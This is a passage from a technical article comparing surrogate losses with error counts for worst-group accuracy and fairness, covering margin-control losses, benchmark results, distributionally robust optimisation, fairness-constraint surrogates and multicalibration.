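Puli and colleagues used Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Its groups combine the toxicity label with the demographic identities a comment mentions. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on the images and BERT, a language model, on the comments. For comparison, they included JTT and CNC, two methods that first train a model to predict where the shortcut fails and then use those predictions to train a second model.

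Each cell shows two worst-group accuracies. The first comes from choosing settings and stopping points by worst-group accuracy on validation data, a held-out set used for such choices. The second comes from choosing them by average accuracy across classes, without any shortcut labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
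| σ-damped | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |
| marg-log | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| JTT | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| CNC | 81.1% / 67.8% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 68.8% / 61.4% |

Every margin-control loss beat cross-entropy in all six comparisons. Without shortcut labels, they all also beat JTT and CNC. But each figure is an average of only two runs, and the cross-entropy result of 72.8% on CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

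Worst-group accuracy rose further, to 89%, when Puli and colleagues trained with the σ-damped loss on a subset of CelebA with equal group sizes. Many of the remaining errors were on images whose hair colour seemed to be mislabelled.

### How much of the gain comes from tuning?

The margin-control losses have extra settings, so more runs were tried for them than for cross-entropy, and the best of many runs tends to score higher than the best of a few. On the image datasets, Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for cross-entropy. Including the extra settings, they tried 24 combinations for the σ-damped loss, 56 for σ-stitch and up to 96 for the other two.

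This probably doesn't explain the whole gain on CelebA. Cross-entropy exceeded 60% there with only two of the eight combinations, while each margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight once its own settings were tuned.

The losses also treated the two classes differently. In each of the three datasets, more than 75% of examples share one label, so Puli and colleagues gave each class its own temperature or target margin. Their cross-entropy baseline had no such adjustment, so some of the improvement may come from favouring the rarer class.

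*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a separate benchmark, allows a rough check. It compares 20 methods on 12 datasets, using over 10,000 trained models and the same number of tuning trials for each method. The table shows worst-group accuracy when neither the training nor the validation data has group labels. The class-weighted column covers three ways of giving the rarer class more weight in cross-entropy.

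| Dataset | Cross-entropy, Puli and colleagues | Cross-entropy, Yang and colleagues | Class-weighted, Yang and colleagues | Margin control, Puli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 57.5% | 57.6% | 65.4–69.6% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 69.1% | 71.0–74.4% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.7% | 63.2% | 59.3–68.6% | 65.6–67.8% |

The two teams' cross-entropy baselines agree closely, so Puli and colleagues do not seem to have weakened theirs. But class weights alone recover much of margin control's gain on CelebA and, with the right weights, all of it on CivilComments. Showing the rarer class more often, another standard remedy, gave 74.1% on CelebA. The evidence for margin control is strongest on Waterbirds, where marg-log and spectral decoupling beat the best class weighting by more than three points. The two teams trained their models differently, so small differences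 between the columns mean little.

The rule for choosing a model can matter more than the loss. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for when to stop training against the best possible stopping point on six datasets. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average, and by 30.9 points on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class was highest lowered it by only 1.8 points, and this rule needs no group labels. Puli and colleagues found that validating with group labels raised cross-entropy's result on CelebA by 15.3 points, and the best new loss added another 10.0 points.

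A model with high worst-group accuracy can also do badly on other measures. Yang and colleagues found that, on several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision. Precision is the share of cases assigned a label that actually have it, so a medical model could find more of a group's sick patients while raising many more false alarms.

### Focal loss and LDAM

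Yang and colleagues also tested two alternatives to cross-entropy. Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's probability for the true label and γ is a positive setting, so confident correct predictions count for less. LDAM subtracts a fixed amount from the score of the true class, and this amount is larger for rarer classes. These are the worst-group accuracies on the eight two-class datasets, again without group labels.

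| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Focal | LDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.6% | 70.9% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 56.9% | 57.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 61.9% | 28.4% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.1% | 81.0% | 83.6% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 68.7% | 66.6% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 80.4% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 42.1% | 36.0% |

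Across all 12 datasets, cross-entropy averaged 59.9%, focal loss 57.9% and LDAM 56.0%. Each alternative beat cross-entropy on only three datasets, by at most 2.5 points. Two methods that train a network normally and then refit its last layer on balanced data averaged about 66%.

The shape of focal loss helps explain why it has so little effect. At large margins, 1 − p is about e^(−margin), so focal loss is about e^(−(1 + γ)·margin). This multiplies every example's margin by the same factor, so a linear model that separates the data still tends towards the ordinary max-margin classifier. LDAM only shifts margins by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as they grow.

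The benchmark doesn't include hinge loss or squared loss, so it can't show how hinge loss and cross-entropy compare by group. Like the experiments of Puli and colleagues, it dates from 2023 and uses networks such as ResNet and BERT, which are small by 2026 standards.

### A different margin for each group

When researchers know every training example's group, they can build the groups into the loss. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues, in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proposed the vector-scaling loss in 2021:

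ω·ln(1 + e^ι·e^(−Δ·margin))

Each group has its own ω, ι and Δ. Once the model gets every training example right and the margins are large, the loss is approximately

e^(−(Δ·margin − ι − ln ω))

The terms ι and ln ω are fixed shifts, so their effect fades as the margins grow, like that of ordinary group weights. Δ multiplies the margin, so its effect persists. Kini and colleagues prove that, when a linear model can separate the data, the limiting classifier has the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1/Δ. This classifier does not depend on ω or ι.

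In the earlier example with a 95% majority and a 5% minority, the max-margin classifier has weights (1, 1) and gives both groups a margin of 1. Setting Δ to ½ for the minority and 1 for the majority changes the weights to (1, 1.5), which doubles the minority's margin and leaves the majority's at 1.

Δ can also change which group a model serves on new cases. In Shamir's formula for models with many noise features, the required margin becomes 1/Δ instead of 1. If Δ is proportional to each group's size, a common choice, the classifier in the two-group example with one weight switches from A to B when m passes 1 instead of 7/3. Discarding majority examples causes the same shift.

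A small Δ can hurt the minority early in training. When all scores are still zero, Δ affects the gradient exactly as a weight on the loss would, so a group with a small Δ has less influence. Raising the group's ω or ι counteracts this. In simulations by Kini and colleagues, training reached a good classifier much faster with the offset added.

The Waterbirds experiment tested the loss with Δ equal to (group size / largest group size)^0.3. For waterbirds photographed on land, which make up 1.2% of the training data, this requires a margin nearly 3.5 times that of the largest group. The results are averages over ten runs.

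| Settings that vary by group | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary cross-entropy) | 68.1% | 2.2 points |
| ι | 70.1% | 2.6 points |
| Δ | 75.4% | 2.2 points |
| ι and Δ | 76.7% | 2.3 points |

Most of the gain comes from Δ, as the theory predicts. The comparison avoids two of the problems with tuning, because Kini and colleagues reported results from the last of 300 epochs and did not tune the exponent of 0.3. But it covers only one dataset with groups. Adding Δ to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 75.2% to 79.9%.

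The vector-scaling loss requires knowing the group of every training example, but the trained model doesn't need the group to classify new cases. Kini and colleagues calculate that, on Gaussian data, raising the minority's required margin narrows the gap in true positive rates between groups but increases the overall error rate.

### Later bounds on worst-group error

Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, compared the loss with and without Δ in a linear model. Their data have core features that follow the label and shortcut features that disagree with it in the minority, plus Gaussian noise. Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of features, R is the total strength of the core and shortcut signals, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

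If Δ is roughly proportional to group size, and ω and ι are set to match, worst-group error is at most Q(c·R/√d) for some constant c. The size of the minority doesn't appear in this bound. With Δ = 1 for everyone, worst-group error is at least

Q(c·R·√(n/d)·(1/τ + core advantage + a small term))

Here τ is the ratio of majority to minority examples, and the core advantage is the difference between the two signals' strengths, divided by R. If the signals are equally strong and τ is large enough, this error stays above a fixed level as the model grows, whatever the values of ω and ι. With a suitable Δ, the error falls towards zero.

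The theorems assume that the number of features is at least of order n², where n is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds would require about 23 million features, but a ResNet-50 passes only 2,048 to its last layer. The proofs also use an exponential version of the loss, and Behnia and colleagues tested the theorems only on simulated data.

This work also shows a limit of the argument for equal margins. When features vastly outnumber examples, training with the vector-scaling loss gives every example the same value of Δ·margin. Behnia and colleagues note that earlier work found a similar pattern for cross-entropy, which has no Δ and so gives every example the same margin. A classifier trained without Δ can still do badly on new minority cases, so equal margins protect a minority only under further conditions, such as having fewer features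 than examples. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that large models have many equal-margin solutions and rely on experiments for that case.

Ordinary weights would keep their effect under a loss with a polynomial tail, such as 1/(1 + margin^K). At large margins, the loss with weight ω is about ω/margin^K, which equals 1/(ω^(−1/K)·margin)^K. The weight therefore multiplies the margin by a constant, as Δ does. Puli and colleagues point out that such losses do not lead to the max-margin classifier, but leave open whether these losses also favour shortcuts.

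### Minimising mistakes directly

None of these experiments compares a surrogate with the zero-one loss, although this is possible for linear models on small datasets. Nguyen and Sanner proposed several methods in 2013, some exact and some approximate. Bonyadi and Reutens describe the fastest of these, which replaces the zero-one loss with a smooth step, the sigmoid loss. The method starts with a gentle slope and steepens it in stages to about 100 times its initial steepness, starting each search from the previous solution. It gets close to the fewest possible mistakes but isn't guaranteed to reach that minimum.

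Nguyen and Sanner's exact branch-and-bound method searches the possible classifiers while ruling out whole sets of them. He and Little estimate that, for 150 examples with three features, this method could take about 317 years in the worst case, compared with 1.2 seconds for their own algorithm. They used their algorithm to find the highest training accuracy that any linear classifier can achieve on six public datasets.

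| Examples | Features | Fewest mistakes | Support vector machine (hinge) | Logistic regression (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 283 | 3 | 77.0% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| 72 | 5 | 80.6% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| 89 | 6 | 95.5% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| 704 | 2 | 97.3% | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| 502 | 4 | 78.7% | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| 975 | 3 | 94.5% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

Using a surrogate loss raises the error rate by 0.4 to 7 percentage points. On the first dataset, logistic regression makes 76 mistakes and the best linear classifier makes 65. If all 11 extra mistakes fell in a subgroup of 28 cases, logistic regression would be 39 percentage points less accurate on that subgroup. The extra mistakes could also be spread so evenly that no subgroup's accuracy changes noticeably. The results don't include accuracy by subgroup, so we can't tell which happens.

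Making the fewest mistakes on a sample doesn't guarantee the fewest on new cases. Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?*, compared minimising cross-entropy with minimising the number of training mistakes on two Gaussian classes with equal spread, using a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. With 20 examples per feature and equally common classes, the direction learned by minimising cross-entropy had a cosine of about 0.98 with the ideal direction, compared with about 0.85 for minimising mistakes. With the decision boundary halfway between the classes, these correspond to error rates of about 5% and 8%.

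Cross-entropy has an advantage on these data because the log-odds are linear in the features, so there is no mismatch in the full population. The zero-one loss ignores how far each example lies from the boundary, which wastes information when examples are scarce. However, He and Little found that the exact classifier was also more accurate on held-out data for most of their real datasets. A comparison on the training data alone would mix the effect of the surrogate with overfitting, so a test of mismatch by subgroup would need held-out cases from every group.

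## Do group-aware training objectives escape the mismatch?

Most group-aware objectives do not escape the mismatch. They change the goal of training but still replace a count of mistakes or selections with a smooth surrogate, which can lead to a different classifier than the count itself would. The main exception is to learn probabilities that are correct within every group and choose the labels afterwards. In theory this removes the mismatch, but it requires a flexible model, a lot of data and sometimes an impractical amount of computing.

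### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the average loss in the worst of many possible populations rather than in the observed one. These populations contain the same cases in different proportions, up to some limit. A popular version, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), averages the loss over only the cases with the highest losses, such as the top 10%. A neglected minority is likely to be among those cases, so the method seems to protect it even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it.

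Under the zero-one loss, however, this kind of DRO adds nothing to ordinary training. All mistakes have the same loss, so the worst population is one that contains more of them. For example, a classifier that gets 4% of all cases wrong has a 40% error rate on its worst 10% of cases, and one that gets 6% wrong has a 60% error rate. The worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate and never falls as that rate rises, so the classifier with the fewest mistakes also has the lowest worst-case error rate.

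Hu and colleagues proved this in 2018 for limits based on f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. In *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024), Holland calls the effect criterion collapse and extends the result to many other criteria, including quantiles of the loss. CVaR over the worst 10% of cases even gives the same score to a classifier that gets 10% of cases wrong and one that gets 90% wrong, because the worst 10% are all mistakes for both.

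Apart from such ties, any change DRO makes to the best choice of labels must come from the surrogate. Holland illustrates this with two classifiers that always predict opposite labels. Suppose 95% of people lie near the boundary, 5% lie twice as far out, and each classifier labels only one of these groups correctly.

| | Serves the 95% | Serves the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of the 95% | 2 | −2 |
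| Margin of the 5% | −4 | 4 |
| Error rate | 5% | 95% |
| Error rate among the worst 9% of cases | 56% | 100% |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.32 | 2.02 |
| Average cross-entropy among the worst 9% | 2.29 | 2.13 |
| Largest cross-entropy | 4.02 | 2.13 |

Ordinary cross-entropy training picks the classifier that serves the 95%, as would either version of the zero-one loss. Minimising cross-entropy over the worst 9% of cases picks the other classifier, which makes 19 times as many mistakes, because its mistakes are closer to the boundary. Holland's example allows only these two score functions. If training could also shrink the scores, setting them all to zero would minimise the largest cross-entropy but give no usable labels.

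With a flexible enough model, the collapse also occurs with surrogate losses. Holland proves this for a family of criteria that includes tilted risk, which averages e^(γ·loss) instead of the loss, so that large losses count for more. If the surrogate is convex and has a negative slope at zero, its exponential does too. Minimising tilted risk is therefore the same as ordinary training with another classification-calibrated surrogate, and over the class of all functions it leads to the lowest error rate. For example, tilted cross-entropy with γ = 1 is exponential loss plus a constant. The theorem does not cover CVaR, which ignores every loss below a cut-off.

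Holland also trained networks on four image datasets with five criteria, including CVaR, DRO and tilted risk, and chose each criterion's setting by validation accuracy. In every trial, the best setting for tilted risk was γ = 0, which is ordinary training. Test accuracy was about the same for all five criteria. Holland did not measure accuracy by group.

### Minimax training with known groups

Fixed groups are different because reweighting must give every example in a group the same weight, so it cannot single out the mistakes. Minimizing overall error and minimizing worst-group error can then favor different classifiers. Suppose a majority group is 90% of the population. A classifier that gets everyone in the majority right and half of the minority wrong has an overall error rate of 5% and a worst-group error rate of 50%. One that gets 10% of each group wrong has an error rate of 10% on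 both measures. The two goals coincide again in the case described earlier, where the features identify the groups and the model class contains every function.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that minimises the highest group loss. Each round trains a model on weighted groups, then raises the weight of the groups with high losses. The final classifier picks one of these models at random for each prediction. With K groups, its worst-group loss is within ε of the lowest possible after ln K/(2ε²) rounds, or about 6,900 rounds for four groups and ε = 0.01.

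The proof assumes that every round finds the exact minimiser of the weighted loss, which is realistic for a convex loss but not for the zero-one loss. When Diana and colleagues use logistic regression, the guarantee therefore applies to cross-entropy, but their plots show error rates. They call the algorithm a "principled heuristic" in that setting.

The earlier one-weight example, with group A (70% of people) at x = 1 and group B (30%) at x = 3, shows how far the two can diverge. Tossing a coin to choose between the classifier that serves A and the one that serves B gives each group a 50% error rate, and no method can do better for the worse-off group.

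With cross-entropy, the minimax algorithm starts by counting A as 70% and B as 30%, and the resulting model serves B. A then has the higher loss, so the algorithm counts A for more. The two groups' pulls on the model's weight balance at zero when A counts as 75%, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. With the algorithm's usual step sizes, the weight stays negative as it approaches zero. Both groups' cross-entropy approaches 0.693, the lowest achievable worst-group value, but the model misclassifies all of A in every round.

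The mismatch can be smaller on real data. Diana and colleagues studied 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank, grouped by job, and traced how overall loss rises as the limit on the worst group's loss becomes stricter. The curve had a similar shape for cross-entropy and for error rates, so cross-entropy seems to have been a good surrogate there.

They also compared minimax training with a requirement of equal error rates on the COMPAS reoffending data, with groups defined by race and by sex. Under minimax training, the highest group error rate was about 32.5%, and some groups were as low as 29.5%. Requiring equal rates raised every group's error rate to between 38% and 39%. These are training errors, and the models were pairs of linear regressions. The algorithm for equal errors gives some examples negative weights, which makes a convex loss non-convex and rules out ordinary logistic regression.

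### Equal selection rates and equal accuracy

Many fairness methods constrain the predictions instead of targeting the worst-off group. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give the label +1 to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups, but neither constraint requires equal accuracy.

In the version of the two-group example where each group contains both labels, the label is the sign of x in group A and the opposite sign in group B. A classifier that predicts the sign of x assigns +1 to half of each group, and so does one that predicts the opposite sign. Both satisfy demographic parity exactly, but each misclassifies every example in one group. The constraint therefore does not stop a surrogate loss from choosing the classifier that serves only the smaller group.

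Equal opportunity rules out both classifiers but still allows a large accuracy gap between the groups. With B's cases at x = 3 and x = −3, the score 2 − x correctly classifies every positive case in both groups. It also labels A's negative cases +1, so accuracy is 50% in A and 100% in B.

On real data, a model can also meet a limit on selection rates and still be much more accurate for one group than another. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) required the lower selection rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, a threshold familiar from US employment law. On the Adult census data, a network that met this limit correctly classified 91.5% of women and 76.4% of men. On law school records, a linear model that met it correctly classified 92.4% of one group and 77.9% of the other.

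### A second surrogate inside the constraint

A selection rate is a count, so it has the same zero gradient as the number of mistakes. Training therefore needs a surrogate for the constraint too. The simplest surrogate requires the average score to be the same in each group, which is equivalent to requiring zero covariance between score and group.

Two groups can have the same average score but very different selection rates. Suppose 10% of one group score 9 and the rest score −1, while half of the other group score 1 and half score −1. Both averages are zero, but a classifier that selects people with positive scores selects 10% of the first group and 50% of the second.

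*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines the surrogate-fairness gap as the true difference in selection rates minus the difference according to the surrogate. Points far from the boundary can make this gap large, since a selected person counts as 1 in the true rate but can add any positive amount to an average score. With logistic regression, such points made up 7.6% of the test cases in the Adult data, 5.1% in COMPAS and 0.8% in Bank Marketing, a dataset on a bank's telephone campaigns. The classifier selected almost all of them, so most shifted the average score in the same direction.

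Yao and colleagues propose a bounded surrogate, 1/(1 + e^(−k·score)), which approaches a step from 0 to 1 as k grows. They trained linear classifiers with several surrogates for demographic parity. Each cell below shows test accuracy, then the difference in selection rates in percentage points.

| Surrogate in the fairness term | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 83.8% / 18.2 | 91.0% / 19.2 | 66.6% / 28.1 |
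| Score itself | 81.0% / 6.0 | 89.2% / 3.7 | 63.6% / 3.9 |
| Hinge-like, max(0, score + 1) | 80.8% / 5.1 | 89.1% / 3.5 | 62.5% / 3.3 |
| Sigmoid, k = 1 | 80.2% / 3.3 | 88.9% / 2.1 | 62.9% / 3.4 |
| Sigmoid, k chosen from five values | 80.5% / 2.9 | 88.9% / 1.4 | 62.7% / 3.0 |

Each of these surrogates removes most of the disparity. The advantage of the bounded ones is clearest on Adult, where the standard deviations are between 1 and 2.5 points. On Bank Marketing, the standard deviations are 3 to 4.5 points, which is more than the differences between surrogates. The tunable sigmoid also had an advantage because Yao and colleagues chose k by how fair the results were on validation data.

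Another remedy repeatedly rescales one group's surrogate to close the gap on the training data. On the Adult dataset, it reduced the disparity from 6.0 to 5.3 points when the surrogate was the score itself, but raised it from 3.3 to 3.7 points with the ordinary sigmoid.

Khatti and colleagues also use bounded, non-convex surrogates, but impose them as hard constraints instead of adding a penalty to the loss. One surrogate is a sigmoid and the other is a straight ramp from 0 to 1 with rounded corners. With the unscaled sigmoid, the trained models satisfied the surrogate constraint but fell well short of the required ratio of selection rates. With the ramp, they came close to it. Multiplying the scores by 50 before applying either surrogate brought the actual ratios very close to the required ones. Limiting covariance also reduced the disparity, but there was no simple way to tell which limit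 would produce a ratio of 80%.

A steeper surrogate helps because its values lie closer to 0 or 1, which tightens the limit on the true difference. Suppose the surrogate is within γ of the correct value, 0 or 1, for every case, and the constraint keeps the surrogate difference below ε. The true difference is then at most (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), or 7.4 percentage points for ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.05. The theorem in Khatti and colleagues gives ε + γ, which is slightly too low. The limit in Yao and colleagues, ε/2 + γ, cannot hold in general, because when γ is zero the true difference equals the surrogate difference and can exceed ε/2.

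A steep surrogate makes the constraint accurate, but the rest of the objective is still cross-entropy. Even an accurate constraint cannot help in the symmetric two-group example, because both classifiers already satisfy demographic parity.

### Matching the two surrogates

An objective with a fairness penalty combines a surrogate for accuracy with one for fairness, and two surrogates that are each sensible can give the wrong labels when combined. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, worked out when the combination gives the right labels, a property they call fairness-aware Fisher consistency. This property is the counterpart of ordinary classification calibration, and both assume a model class that contains every function.

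For demographic parity, let λ be the strength of the penalty. Let g be the probability that someone with given features belongs to the group the penalty holds back, usually the one selected more often, and π that group's share of the population. The best classifier under the combined objective predicts +1 when

η − λ·(g − π) > ½

where η is again the share of people with those features whose label is +1. People who resemble the group with the higher selection rate therefore face a higher threshold.

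Song and colleagues prove that, for convex surrogates whose combined objective is strictly convex, consistency depends only on the surrogates' slopes at a score of zero. One of their conditions, which has no counterpart in ordinary classification, is that the accuracy surrogate's slope for a positive case minus its slope for a negative case must equal the fairness surrogate's slope for a member of the group minus its slope for a non-member.

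Cross-entropy has slopes of −½ and +½ with respect to the score, a difference of −1. The usual covariance penalty corresponds to slopes of π − 1 for members and π for others, also a difference of −1, so cross-entropy and this penalty satisfy the condition. Hinge loss has slopes of −1 and +1, a difference of −2, so with the same penalty it produces the labels that would be right for half the chosen λ. An experiment that swaps cross-entropy for hinge loss and keeps λ fixed can therefore change the strength of the fairness requirement as well as the loss.

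For the cross-entropy pair, Song and colleagues also prove a calibration inequality:

excess fairness-aware risk ≤ √(½ × excess surrogate risk)

An excess surrogate risk of 0.005 therefore allows an excess of up to 0.05 in a risk that counts each mistake as one half. This matches the ordinary cross-entropy bound of about 0.10 on excess error. The fairness penalty does not loosen this bound, but it also does not prevent most of the excess from falling on a small group.

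If the penalty is too strong, the objective has no minimum, because the penalty is linear in the score and has no lower limit, while cross-entropy rises by at most one unit for each unit of score. This happens when η − λ·(g − π) falls below 0 or rises above 1 for some people, since training can then keep lowering the objective by making their scores more extreme. For people with η = 0.1 and g − π = 0.4, the limit on λ is 0.25. In a simulation where the limit was 1.18, the excess risk was small at moderate values of λ and rose steeply beyond the limit.

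Song and colleagues applied the method to 150,000 consumer credit records, of which 6.7% ended in serious delinquency. They treated a missed delinquency as four times as costly as a false alarm and added a penalty, weighted by λ, meant to equalize true positive rates between borrowers under 25 and everyone else. Without the penalty, a linear support vector machine had a gap of 12.7 percentage points. At λ = 0.9 the gap fell to 0.15 points and the average cost was almost unchanged, but at λ = 2 the gap was 48.9 points. Logistic regression reached a gap of 0.5 points at λ = 0.4, and its costs rose noticeably at higher values, so a λ tuned for one loss does not carry over to the other.

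The near-zero gaps are less precise than they look. Only about 217 of the delinquent borrowers were under 25, so their true positive rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. Song and colleagues also chose the best λ using the same results they report.

### Correcting a classifier after training

Another approach leaves training unchanged and adjusts the predictions afterwards. In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed choosing the final label from the model's score and the person's group, partly at random if necessary, so that true and false positive rates match across groups. The method doesn't need the other features, so anyone can apply it to a finished model.

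Woodworth and colleagues show that the corrected classifier is at least as accurate as any other with equal error rates across groups if the model class contains every function, the loss is strictly convex, and training reaches the exact minimum. In their earlier example, one feature predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and group membership does so 90% of the time. Hinge loss scores contained no information the correction could use there because hinge loss is not strictly convex.

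Strict convexity is not enough if the model class is restricted. Suppose a linear model may use only one feature. On the same population, minimising either squared loss or cross-entropy selects group membership. Correction cannot recover the information in the other feature, so the only correction that equalises the rates gives everyone the same prediction, with a squared loss of 0.25. A model that used the other feature would have had equal rates without correction and a squared loss of 0.16.

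Woodworth and colleagues recommend including the fairness requirement in training and then using separate data to correct any remaining violation. They prove that this two-step method makes nearly the best use of the data, but also that learning such a classifier is computationally hard. To make the method practical, they replace the full requirement with a weaker one about correlations, which makes training with a convex loss feasible for linear models. This version therefore uses surrogates for both the loss and the fairness requirement.

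### Probabilities that hold in every group

A predictor whose probabilities are right for many groups at once is a better starting point for later decisions. A predictor is calibrated if, among the people it gives probability v, a share v have the label +1. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, also requires this within each of many overlapping subsets of people. The training method repeatedly finds a subset and a predicted probability where the actual share differs, and shifts the prediction toward that share. Each shift lowers the squared error, so the process ends.

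Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2022 that such a predictor can also be an omnipredictor, which means that the loss can be chosen after training. A simple rule then turns each probability into a decision, and under the chosen loss these decisions are about as good as those of any model in a given comparison class. For the zero-one loss, the rule predicts +1 when the probability is above ½.

The argument for the zero-one loss is short. Take any classifier in the comparison class, and look only at people to whom the predictor gives the probability v. Suppose the classifier labels a share q of them +1. If the subsets include the people whom this classifier labels +1, then a share v of those people truly have the label +1, and the same share holds for the rest. The classifier's error rate among all of them is therefore

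q·(1 − v) + (1 − q)·v

This is a weighted average of 1 − v and v, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. Giving everyone the more likely label achieves that smaller value. The omnipredictor therefore makes no more mistakes than any classifier in the class, with no surrogate gap.

The same argument works within a group if the subsets include, for each classifier in the class, the group members it labels +1. The omnipredictor is then at least as accurate in that group as the classifier in the class that is most accurate there. This guarantee is stronger than minimax fairness, which improves only the worst-off group, and it allows groups to overlap. But it covers only groups that someone has listed in advance and that the features identify. In lending or insurance, the law may forbid using group membership as a feature.

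The choice of subsets determines whether the mismatch disappears. In the symmetric two-group example with B at x = ±7/3, where the surrogates switch between the groups, a predictor that assigns everyone a 50% probability is calibrated, and its errors are uncorrelated with x. That is enough for it to match every linear score on hinge loss and cross-entropy. But it gives everyone the same label and is right for only half of them, while using the sign of x as the label is right for 70%.

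Adding the subset with positive x exposes the problem, because 70% of those people have the label +1. The corrected predictor assigns a 70% probability of +1 to people with positive x and 30% to people with negative x, so it classifies everyone in A correctly and everyone in B incorrectly. Adding B's members with positive x, who all have the label −1, and B's members with negative x makes the predictions correct for everyone. The check on correlations takes little compute but has the same weakness as the surrogate, and removing that weakness requires checks based on the classifiers and groups themselves.

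Those checks need data from every group at every predicted probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 740 cases are enough to estimate one share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. About 3,500 cases per share are enough to estimate a million shares at once, because the number of cases needed for each grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks. But if a group is 1% of the population and its predictions are spread evenly over ten values, getting 3,500 cases at each value takes a sample of about 3.5 million.

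Even checking that a finished classifier treats groups alike can take a sample of similar size. Woodworth and colleagues give a test that distinguishes true and false positive rates that are equal across groups from rates that differ by 10 percentage points. If the rarest combination of group and label is 1% of the population, their guarantee at 95% confidence requires about a million cases. Both figures are conservative upper bounds, so less data may be enough in practice.

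The other limit is computation. In 2025, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim gave an algorithm for omniprediction over the whole population that needs little more data than minimising a single loss. But it relies on a routine that finds the best model in the comparison class. If that class contains all linear classifiers, a fast method with a small enough error would contradict Huang and Juba's hardness result.

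The omnipredictor is also not a linear classifier. A lender or hospital that needs a simple linear rule can use the omnipredictor as a benchmark to measure how much each group loses under that rule, but would still have to choose which group the rule gets wrong.
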